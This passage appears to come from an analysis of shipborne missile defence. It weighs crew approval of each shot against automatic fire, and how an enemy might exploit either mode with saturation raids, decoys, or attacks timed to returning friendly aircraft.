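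### Can an enemy exploit the delay?

An enemy who learns how long approval takes can send more missiles than the crew has time to approve shots against. If every shot needs approval and the crew has time for eight, at least 11 per cent of a nine-missile raid gets through for lack of approval. That share rises to 33 per cent with twelve missiles and half with sixteen. Real threats also make up more of the tracks in such a raid, so *p* rises along with *d*, and the case for approving every shot quickly fails.

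Commanders should therefore estimate *d* for the attack a competent enemy would choose, which may be very different from the attack on an average night. An approval rule that works well against single missiles may fail in the first serious raid.

An enemy can also exploit automatic fire. He can send cheap decoys to use up interceptors, or attack while jets are returning so that the defenders may shoot down their own aircraft. He does not need to know the system's settings to time such an attack, because he can see or guess when a carrier's aircraft are due back.

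The system could require approval until there are more fast tracks than the crew can handle, then switch to automatic fire. An enemy would then gain much less from sending a ninth missile, but could trigger automatic fire by sending nine decoys just as friendly jets return. The switch should therefore apply only in the direction of the raid, and only to tracks that move in ways no friendly jet would, such as at 700 metres per second just above the sea.

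The delay would still help a missile that flies at a jet's speed along the jets' route to get through. Changing the mode cannot solve that problem without putting the jets at risk. The defenders have to identify their own aircraft more reliably, or send them to wait elsewhere until the raid is over.
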